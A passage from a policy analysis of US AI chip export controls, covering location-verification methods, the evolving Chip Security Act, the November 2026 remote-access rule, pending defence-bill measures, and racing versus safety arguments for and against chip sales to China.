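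Those odds hold only if inspectors can recognise a fake. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that people connected with the server maker Super Micro had shipped servers to China and then filled a site with non-working replicas bearing copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works, and suggest having a powered-on chip prove its identity with its key. A visit could then expose a fake, and delay checks could cover the months between visits.

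They also discuss picking a chip at random and giving its owner 24 to 48 hours to send it to a US embassy or a similar office, which BIS doesn't yet do. An owner whose chip was in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. BIS would first need a register of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could spot a false serial number.

A company attestation is a formal statement that a company still has all its chips. It costs very little, and it makes sense for an American cloud company that runs its own data centre abroad and never gives up control of the equipment. It is weaker evidence when a truthful statement would require the company to admit to breaking the law.

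| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay measurement | A connected chip's maximum distance from a server | Misses chips that are offline or in transit | High |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are at a site on a given day | Cost, and staged equipment | High |
| Remote video inspection | Much the same, without the travel | Faked video | Medium |
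| Short-notice return | That a particular chip was nearby | Needs a register and trained staff | High |
| Company attestation | That a company vouches for its chips | Depends on the company's honesty and control | Not rated |

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress to require such checks is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate version. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Commerce could choose delay checks, on-site audits, company attestations or another method it trusts.

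The first version gave Commerce 180 days. A July 2025 redraft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended this to a year and dropped plans for Commerce to study ways of checking what chips compute and of altering chips that smugglers had acquired. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a version written for the NDAA, kept the one-year deadline.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) rearranged the process in June 2026. Commerce would first assess the possible methods, their costs and their effect on American technological leadership. It would then have to require checks only "to the extent consistent with" its own recommendations, so it would not have to require strong checks if it recommended weak ones.

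| | July and August 2025 drafts | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A requirement within a year | An assessment that starts on enactment, with a report to Congress within 210 days |
| Rules | No separate deadline for a proposed rule | Proposed rule within 270 days, final rule and requirement within a year |
| What the check must cover | The chip's location | Illegal diversion to a "destination of concern" |
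| Reports to BIS | Compulsory when a licence holder has credible information of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require them when a check fails to rule out diversion |
| Later improvements | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them |

Destinations of concern are countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that Commerce adds. If a chip licensed for Malaysia turned up in Thailand, the 2025 drafts would require a licence holder who learned of this to report it. The check required by the 2026 text might not cover the move unless Commerce had added Thailand to the list. The 2026 check may be good enough for keeping chips from China, but it is worse for tracking where large amounts of compute are in general.

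The optional reporting duty in the 2026 text is broader in one way because it would cover a chip that had merely gone silent. The 2025 duty applied only when a company had credible information that something was wrong, so a company that didn't look for problems might have had nothing to report. The 2026 text also gives companies reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism before reporting it.

The bill doesn't direct Commerce to require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but it doesn't prohibit them either. Under one provision, the bill is not to be interpreted as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing enforcement powers. Supporters often wrongly describe the bill as banning kill switches,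 and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says it "explicitly forbids" them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42–0 on 26 March 2026. The committee record, as reproduced by CongressDocket, lists this as a recorded vote by "Yeas and Nays", and *UNANIMOUS*, from Rep. Bill Huizenga's office, gives the same count. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) instead reported a voice vote, in which nobody counts individual votes.

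Some cautious people consider the bill too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that it calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones, which would give a smuggler time to prepare. Rehman admits having no legal background, but the June amendment still says "periodic". Commerce could order surprise audits under that wording, but it wouldn't have to.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce could take until the end of 2027 to require the first checks. It could finish its first review of possible improvements at the end of 2028 and then take up to two more years to require them. Frontier labs would probably have replaced their models many times by then.

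### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill's on-chip mechanisms as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology trade associations urged lawmakers to let NIST and industry experts evaluate the technology before requiring it.

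Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor of the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, Foster recalled that Nvidia's representatives reacted to chip tracking in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

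This is second-hand evidence from a supporter of the bill, though Foster is a former physicist who has designed computer chips. It also fits what Nvidia has disclosed. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes the company as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop". Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a version that uses delays.

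On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia will keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the changes as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*.

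Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence runs on about 100,000 chips, so it is now hard to argue that location software can't run on large numbers of them. But the industry also questions how well the checks work against people trying to defeat them, and use by mostly cooperative customers provides little evidence about that. When Nvidia introduced the tool in December 2025, it wouldn't elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, which would put Fleet Intelligence on only about 0.5% of them.

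The trade associations' request for testing is reasonable, since a badly designed mechanism would be hard to replace once it was on millions of chips. But it would be unreasonable to wait for proof that a mechanism works at global scale, because nobody can get that proof without deploying it. The June amendment is a compromise that gives experts time to compare methods and still sets a date for the requirement.

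### The racing case: less smuggling and more sales

Supporters in Congress mostly present the bill as a way to beat China. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it a matter of "winning the AI Arms Race" in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). FDD Action (2026), a national security advocacy group, quotes a former US official's estimate that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading chip designer.

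The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a similar case in *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, estimating that smugglers brought 140,000 advanced AI chips worth $5–7 billion into China in 2024, and that Huawei can make about 200,000 AI chips a year. If the average smuggled chip was even twice as powerful as a Huawei chip, smuggling supplied more computing power than a year of Huawei's production. The smuggling estimate is uncertain because the trade is illegal, and both figures come from a group campaigning for the bill, but they suggest that stopping smuggling could noticeably lengthen the American lead.

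Location checks wouldn't stop smuggling directly. A chip that reaches China can stay disconnected from the servers, and nothing in the bill would switch it off. But BIS would know from the missing responses which buyer had lost the chip, so it could investigate the buyer and refuse to license further sales. The effect on China's compute therefore depends on how quickly BIS acts and on how easily smugglers can set up new front companies.

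A second racing argument for checks is that they would allow more exports. Without them, BIS must either refuse sales to countries where smugglers operate or accept that some of the chips will reach China. The 2025 drafts were meant to open the way for "streamlined and larger shipments" to partners, and the 2026 amendment calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with security mechanisms. More exports should please racers who, like Jensen Huang, want the world to run on American technology.

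The same argument could worry someone who favors caution. If checks lead to larger sales, more companies in more countries will be able to run powerful models, and some may guard them badly. Checks that only enforce existing limits would slow a rival without this side effect.

### The caution case: knowing where large compute is

The first benefit for a cautious person is knowing who could train a frontier model. Training one takes enormous numbers of chips, so a government that knows where the chips are has a good idea of who could do it. At present nobody knows where all of them are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the total, though its survey covered only large sites.

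The bill would fill only part of this gap. It exempts chips inside the United States. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the United States has 75% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity and China has 15%. The bill also wouldn't cover chips that Huawei makes and uses in China. A cautious person worried mainly about what American labs might build would learn little from it.

The second benefit is practice. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export enforcement is a chance to test methods that countries may later need for an agreement on AI safety. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for verifying such agreements, and seven of them include a register of chip locations. Engineers who had run landmark servers for several years would know how often chips at their declared locations fail to respond and which tricks smugglers try first. They couldn't learn this during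 a crisis, when governments might want an agreement within months.

Racers have no strong reason to object to this use of the technology, and some would welcome it as a way to hold China to a deal. But they might object if preparing for an agreement made one more likely, since it could also limit American labs.

### What an agreement would need beyond location

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) defines verification as checking whether a claim is true. Under an export licence, the claim is that a chip is in a certain place. An agreement to slow AI development would mainly require checking that no country is training a forbidden model, which takes much more evidence.

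Koopmanschap and Barten divide the task into three parts. Verifiers must make sure that monitored chips don't do forbidden work, that new chips go to monitored sites, and that no large stock of chips remains hidden.

Inspectors could monitor how chips are used by watching the data centre with tamper-proof cameras and measuring its power use and network traffic. They could also ask the developer to record what its chips did, then catch a false record by repeating a random part of the work on trusted machines and comparing the results. The power and traffic measurements would help to catch work the developer left out of the record. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off.

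New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Verifiers could register each chip at the factory, and location checks could then help confirm that it reached its declared site.

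Hidden chips are the hardest to verify. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite searches will be the first part of verification to fail as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips. Location checks don't help find hidden chips, since a country hiding a data centre wouldn't connect it to a landmark server.

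Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald write that the International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. It then began to use a wider range of information about each country. An AI agreement would similarly need intelligence, interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

An agreement would also have to be reciprocal. Export controls let the United States set terms for buyers of American chips without accepting checks in return, and China would be unlikely to sign a treaty on those terms. If the United States has 75% of the capacity, most of the monitoring would happen in American data centres, where foreign inspectors would be close to the model weights and training methods that labs are trying to protect. Cryptographic methods might let a lab prove what it ran without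 revealing how, but developers haven't shown that they work at the scale of a frontier model.

Each side would also need servers and keys it could trust. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe times recorded by Nvidia's servers, or to assume that the company hadn't kept copies of its chips' keys. American officials would have the same doubts about Huawei. Cameras and power meters outside the chip could avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on who made the chip, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it is still unclear whether such methods can cover every case.

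### Privacy and foreign buyers' trust

Even friendly buyers may dislike American chips that report their location. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to track chips, but argues that a government mandate would suggest growing US control over the technology and make buyers doubt its security and privacy. These doubts would matter to a racer because buyers who turned to Huawei would weaken the American position that the bill is meant to protect.

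The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that an attacker who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate or even disable chips used by the American government and military, since companies would sell the same chips in the United States. It notes that the Senate bill would have officials study ways to modify smuggled chips. The House removed that study from its version in July 2025, which weakens this part of the objection to the House bill.

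The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that delay checks can use the secure channels that chips already have, and reveal less than the power and temperature readings that operators already collect. It also says that companies would hold the location data and contact the government only if they found evidence of diversion or tampering. The first point is persuasive for a well-designed system, but the bill does not guarantee the second. Both the 2025 drafts and the 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information.

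Congress could reduce these worries by limiting what data Commerce may collect and how long it may keep that data. A check only needs to show that a chip is close enough to its approved site, so a company could report a pass or a failure without giving an address. The June amendment also requires Commerce to explain how the rules would work in countries that restrict the export of data, and allows it to vary the method by region.

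Buyers may still worry that location tracking will lead to controls on whether their chips can run. According to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, Foster originally planned to track chips and also stop unlicensed ones from starting up. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and a chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. Foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 because of a Commerce Department letter have reason to share this worry.

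Racers and cautious people could come to disagree about kill switches. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include them, because an agreement is easier to enforce if someone can disable the chips of a country that breaks it. A racer who wants to sell chips around the world would prefer a firm promise that nobody can switch the chips off. Both can support the location checks in the current bill, but a ban on kill switches would rule out a tool that some cautious people want.

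## Controls on chip exports and remote computing

A location check can show only whether a chip is where its licence allows it to be. Export controls determine which chips need a licence and who can get one. Since November 2026 they have also limited how much computing power a data centre abroad may rent to Chinese companies.

### Thresholds, licences and end-use rules

A chip control starts with a performance threshold, usually measured in total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so its TPP is the same. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from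 scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers.

Exporting a chip above the threshold to a listed country requires a licence from BIS. Officials usually refuse applications under a "presumption of denial" and decide each one on its merits under "case-by-case review". BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing its review policy, even if the threshold stays the same.

An end-use rule can require a licence for a chip sale that would otherwise need none, if the seller knows that the buyer plans a restricted use. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that such a use is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the rule by not asking. The controls also cover chips made in Taiwan, because US law applies to some foreign goods made with American technology.

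The first broad controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined a TPP of at least 4,800 with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, as Chiao (2023) explains in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference*. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the thresholds to restrict China further. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models and would have created a worldwide tiered system of chip licences. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

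That announcement left it unclear whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China still needed licences. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that they did, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that nobody knows how many chips these subsidiaries obtained in the year between the announcement and the guidance. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using those chips.

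### The November 2026 rule

Even with those licences in force, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. BIS had said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), mostly keeps this position and regulates the chips rather than the service.

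Since 19 November, anyone who exports an advanced chip, or passes it on abroad, has needed a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12,000,000 TPP, at one data centre or across several linked ones. BIS will review applications case by case.

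Suppose an American cloud company has 2,000 H100s in Malaysia. It can rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer (11.1 million TPP) without a licence under this rule, but not 1,000 (15.8 million). If it starts with 700 and a year later adds 100 more, it needs a licence, because the rule also covers changes of use after delivery.

Data centres that were already over the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are contestable. The threat should still be effective against any operator that wants to buy more American chips.

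The rule has two gaps. It applies when a chip moves to or within a foreign country, so it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because BIS doesn't think they pose the same threat. The chips that run these systems can also train a language model, so a data centre would need a way to check what its customer was running.

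A second part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. Commerce can add countries to this list, and it threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against governments that tolerate evasion. A third part makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer is in a restricted country, which should limit Chinese companies' ability to have AI chips made abroad.

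BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. Nobody had enforced that control, and it would have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement. But it could have let officials stop an American lab from placing a dangerous model in a poorly guarded foreign data centre.

The change also narrowed the purpose of the controls. The Diffusion Rule would have regulated how much computing power most countries could buy, which suits people worried about dangerous models spreading anywhere. The November rule is mainly about China. The dangers that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists, such as better weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, are ones a hostile government might create with AI. BIS also stressed in its announcement that the United States wants the rest of the world to adopt American technology.

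### What 12,000,000 units can do

The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at 36,000 TPP each.

The threshold is small by frontier lab standards. xAI's Colossus cluster had 200,000 H100s and H200s in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. That is more than 260 times the threshold, not counting the cluster's newer chips.

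But a customer just below the threshold, with 758 chips, could still train a substantial model as well as run one. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. At that rate, 758 chips would finish the run in about five months. The reported hours leave out failed experiments, and V3 is now an old model.

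A Chinese company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten data centres. It would struggle to train one large model on all of them, because the chips must exchange data constantly and connecting the sites would probably make them "linked". It could still use each site separately to answer customers' questions or produce training material for another model. The rule is therefore likely to restrict the training of large models more than their use. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues for companies to comment on.

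### Nvidia, Megaspeed and the defence bill

The rule appeared during a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that uses its chips. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) cites The Hill's report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. Accounts of the Senate hearing three weeks later still called Jensen Huang the chief executive. According to a headline in The Information, shown alongside its *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, ties between the two Huangs enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China.

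*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may explain the timing, but officials were already working on a rule that the industry had long expected. Smuggling and renting are also separate problems. At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. That was already illegal, but renting chips to a Chinese company in Singapore generally was not.

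Congress may soon write stricter limits into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Senate Banking chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Politico report that this was Scott's first public sign of support for the bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so Scott's was the last approval needed.

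The AI Overwatch Act, led by Indiana Republican Jim Banks, would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also get 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill also limits remote access, so a future president couldn't remove all restrictions on renting chips remotely by repealing the November rule alone.

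The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators softened the bill so that ASML could service restricted machines in China with American permission, instead of facing a complete ban. China accounts for about 20% of ASML's revenue this year. The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require checks on where exported chips are.

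Banks had already got the Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). Leaders expected to release the combined text within days of Scott's decision. Both chambers still have to pass that text, and Trump has to sign it.

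Trump's record on chip exports is mixed. In November 2025 he said that nobody except the United States would have the most advanced chips, which is close to what the Overwatch Act would require. A month later his administration decided to allow sales of the older but still powerful H200. The White House also backed Nvidia's successful campaign in 2025 to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it and now claimed to support it. Huang said he didn't recall making such a comment.

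### The racing case for refusing sales

Racers who oppose chip sales want to keep as much computing power as possible from China. IFP estimated in December 2025 that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add between 21 and 49 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. The figure depends on how much American labs use the low-precision arithmetic that only the newest chips support. Unlimited sales of the H200 would cut the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

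The H200 came out in 2024, but a buyer can make up for its slower speed by connecting more chips. IFP calculated that a Chinese lab using H200s could build a cluster as good for training as one made of the newest Blackwells for about 50% more money, and expected Beijing to pay part of the difference. For running finished models, IFP found that the two chips offered nearly equal value on many tasks after adjusting for price and comparing them under the same conditions, although Nvidia advertises Blackwell systems as 30 times as fast as the H200.

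A large advantage in computing power lets American labs train bigger models, try more ideas, and run more AI agents, including agents that do AI research. As AI does more of the work of developing new models, the chips used to run models could matter as much to the American lead as the chips used to train them.

Refusing to sell chips to China can also speed up American labs. H200s and Blackwells use some of the same scarce memory and factory capacity, so when supply is tight, a chip made for China can mean one fewer for an American customer. A racer would count this as another benefit, but it is a drawback for a cautious person because a measure intended to slow China could speed up AI development in the United States.

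### The racing case for selling

Other racers want China to keep buying American chips. Developers write their software for the chips they use, and changing suppliers means rewriting and retesting it. If Chinese labs stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and less money for research, and Nvidia has more of both. The US government could also still cut off supply later. This reasoning is behind Huang's principle that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

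The administration partly adopted it in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy on selling some chips to buyers in China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies, but the B200 exceeds both limits.

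BIS attached conditions that show how it tried to protect the American lead:

- The seller must certify that exports won't delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity needed for American customers.
- China may receive no more than half as many units of a product as American customers have received.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no better than declared.
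- The buyer must screen its customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips over the internet.

The 50% cap is looser than it seems because it covers only one product and excludes the computing power that China gets from Huawei, smugglers and rented data centres. But because the cap still limits sales, IFP's figures for unlimited sales are a poor forecast of the January policy's effects.

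Whether sales help the American lead depends on whether each H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's supply. IFP thinks nearly all of them would add to it, because Huawei can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate that Huawei makes about 200,000 AI chips a year supports this view. An H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so even if H200 sales eliminated Huawei's entire output, about 150,000 H200s a year would replace the lost computing power, and any further sales would add to China's total. Huawei's output is growing, so that break-even point will rise.

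The case for selling therefore depends on benefits in later years. Selling gives China more computing power now but may slow the development of its chip industry. Someone who expects the most important AI systems within two or three years should find this a bad trade, since Huawei's position in 2032 would matter little, but someone who expects a contest lasting decades could reasonably accept it.

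China's conduct provides evidence for both sides. In 2025 its regulators banned imports of two weaker Nvidia chips, the H20 and the RTX 6000D, apparently to help domestic chipmakers. This suggests that Beijing takes the danger of depending on American chips seriously. It also suggests that Beijing won't let Nvidia's sales destroy Huawei, because it can reserve part of the market for Chinese chips.

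The H200 policy has been tested too little to show which side is right. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips.

Renting chips could be a compromise. A data centre in Singapore can cut off a Chinese customer within minutes and keep records of what it ran, whereas the United States cannot control a chip once it is sold to a company in Shanghai. A racer might prefer supervised rentals to sales because they create dependence that Washington could exploit, and a cautious person might prefer them because they show what Chinese labs are doing. Yet under the January policy, applications still face a presumption of denial when the same H200 is for a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China. The November rule leaves room for supervised rentals,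 since BIS will consider each application.

### How far the controls have held Chinese labs back

The United States has about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. IFP's ratios are higher because they count only new capacity and assume that no American chips reach China. An earlier IFP report on a different Nvidia chip, the B30A, put America's 2026 advantage at 31 times under those assumptions, and at less than four times if the United States allowed B30A sales.

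The gap between China and the United States is much smaller in models than in chips. China's leading open models were only months behind closed models in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, although Kimi K3 did far worse than American models at building exploits. Neither result suggests that the controls have kept Chinese labs years behind.

Several things could explain why a fivefold gap in computing power leaves Chinese models only months behind. Following takes less computing power than leading, since a follower knows which methods worked and can train on the answers of the leader's models. Chinese labs could also get smuggled chips, buy weaker Nvidia chips legally and rent better ones abroad. IFP reports that they still train their models overwhelmingly on American chips, which shows that they depend on these chips and have managed to get many of them.

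It's hard to tell from this how well the controls work, because nobody knows where Chinese labs would be without them. With unlimited access to chips, they might be level with the American labs or ahead. The controls also had large gaps until recently, so their record is a poor test of a complete cutoff. The evidence does rule out the claim that computing power alone decides how far apart the best models are.

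The next two years should be more informative. If the November rule and the defence bill work, Chinese labs will lose much of their access to rented and smuggled chips as models come to need more computing power to train and run. Chinese models should then fall further behind. If they keep catching up instead, racers will have much less reason to bear the cost of lost sales, and cautious people will have less reason to rely on controls to gain time.

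### Whether the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking

Critics of the controls say that cutting China off gives it a reason to build its own chip industry. Chinese output is rising quickly. IFP cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis that China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, would make about 2.75 times as many processors for Huawei at the end of 2026 as at the start. The Chinese government subsidises domestic chipmakers and steers customers towards them.

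The controls probably contributed to China's push to make its own chips, since a Chinese company that can't be sure of getting Nvidia chips has good reason to help Huawei improve. But China had already set targets for making its own chips in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, seven years before the first broad controls. IFP argues that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the US sold it. The import bans of 2025 fit that argument, because China turned away American chips it could buy.

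China's fast growth in AI chip production also started from a very low base. IFP put China's production at 1–4% of America's in 2025 and expected 1–2% in 2026, so China could fall further behind while making many more chips. Huawei doesn't plan to match Nvidia's H200 until the last quarter of 2027 at the earliest, about three years after customers began using it. IFP says Huawei's software also fails more often than Nvidia's, especially in large clusters, so comparisons of single chips overstate Huawei's performance.

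These are forecasts from December 2025 by an organisation that favours controls, and a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing could prove them wrong. That risk is the main reason to combine limits on chips with limits on the machines that make them. If the United States blocks chips but its allies keep selling and repairing the machines, China has a reason to make its own chips and some of the means to do so. The MATCH Act is meant to take away those means, but it depends more on other governments than the chip controls do, because the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan.

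### The caution case for chip controls

A cautious person can support chip controls because the controls limit the number of developers at the frontier. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader usually cuts more corners on safety when it has more competitors. Chinese labs also publish the weights of many of their best models, and criminals anywhere can get a dangerous model if its weights are public. If a chip shortage delayed such a model by six months, banks and hospitals would have six more months to fix the flaws it could exploit.

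Controls could also give the United States room to slow down, because a rival short of chips can't catch up quickly. But nothing in the November rule or the three bills requires American labs to slow down, and a racer who supports the controls may want to use the lead to speed up.

The last argument is that the United States could offer to relax the controls in exchange for an agreement to limit dangerous AI and allow inspections, since China wants the chips. A country short of chips also gives up less by accepting a limit. But the controls could make the United States less interested in a deal, because a government that expects its lead to keep growing may see no reason to accept limits itself.

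The Overwatch Act would affect this bargaining because, for at least 18 months, the president could not offer China Blackwell chips without a new law. That would prevent a president from trading them for something unrelated to safety, such as soybean purchases, and might convince Beijing that only a serious offer would change American policy. It would also make a quick agreement harder. A cautious person who wanted an early treaty could ask Congress to let the ban lapse if China accepted verified limits on its AI, but a racer might see that exception as the law's greatest weakness.

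However, controls may make China more hostile and so more willing to take risks. A lab with few chips might also cut safety testing first, since tests use computing power without making the model better. The November rule's case-by-case review could reduce the danger to safety testing if BIS licensed computing power for safety research that outsiders could inspect. BIS would then need a way to check what the chips were running.

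### Compute thresholds at home

Governments can apply the same kind of threshold to domestic companies. President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of its safety tests. It also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical speed above 10²⁰ operations a second. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define the frontier models it covers.

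The table converts the thresholds into H100s. The figure for Biden's order is a range because the order didn't specify the numerical precision of the arithmetic.

| Threshold | What it does | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 per chip, with fast connections (2022) | Requires a licence to send the chip to China | About a third of one |
| TPP of 21,000 per chip, with a bandwidth limit (January 2026) | Allows case-by-case review of weaker chips for China | About 1.3 |
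| 12,000,000 TPP per data centre (November 2026) | Requires a licence to provide more to Chinese-headquartered companies | About 758 |
| 10²⁰ operations a second per cluster (Biden's order, revoked) | Required a report to the US government | About 50,000 to 100,000 |

The United States now requires permission for a Chinese company to rent about a hundredth as much computing power abroad as an American company could own at home without reporting it under Biden's order. The two thresholds are consistent because they have different purposes. Biden's order was meant to identify the few developers who might create new dangers, while the November rule is meant to keep Chinese labs away from the frontier. A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would take about ten years to train one model that Biden's order would have covered.

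Biden's reporting duty gave officials early knowledge of large training runs, which they could have used to decide which models to test first, but it didn't directly slow anyone down. CAISI now gets that kind of information only from labs that have agreed to provide it. Racers could accept such a duty, because a few reports a year would burden a lab very little and the government would learn what its own industry could do. Their main objection would be that reporting might lead to licensing.

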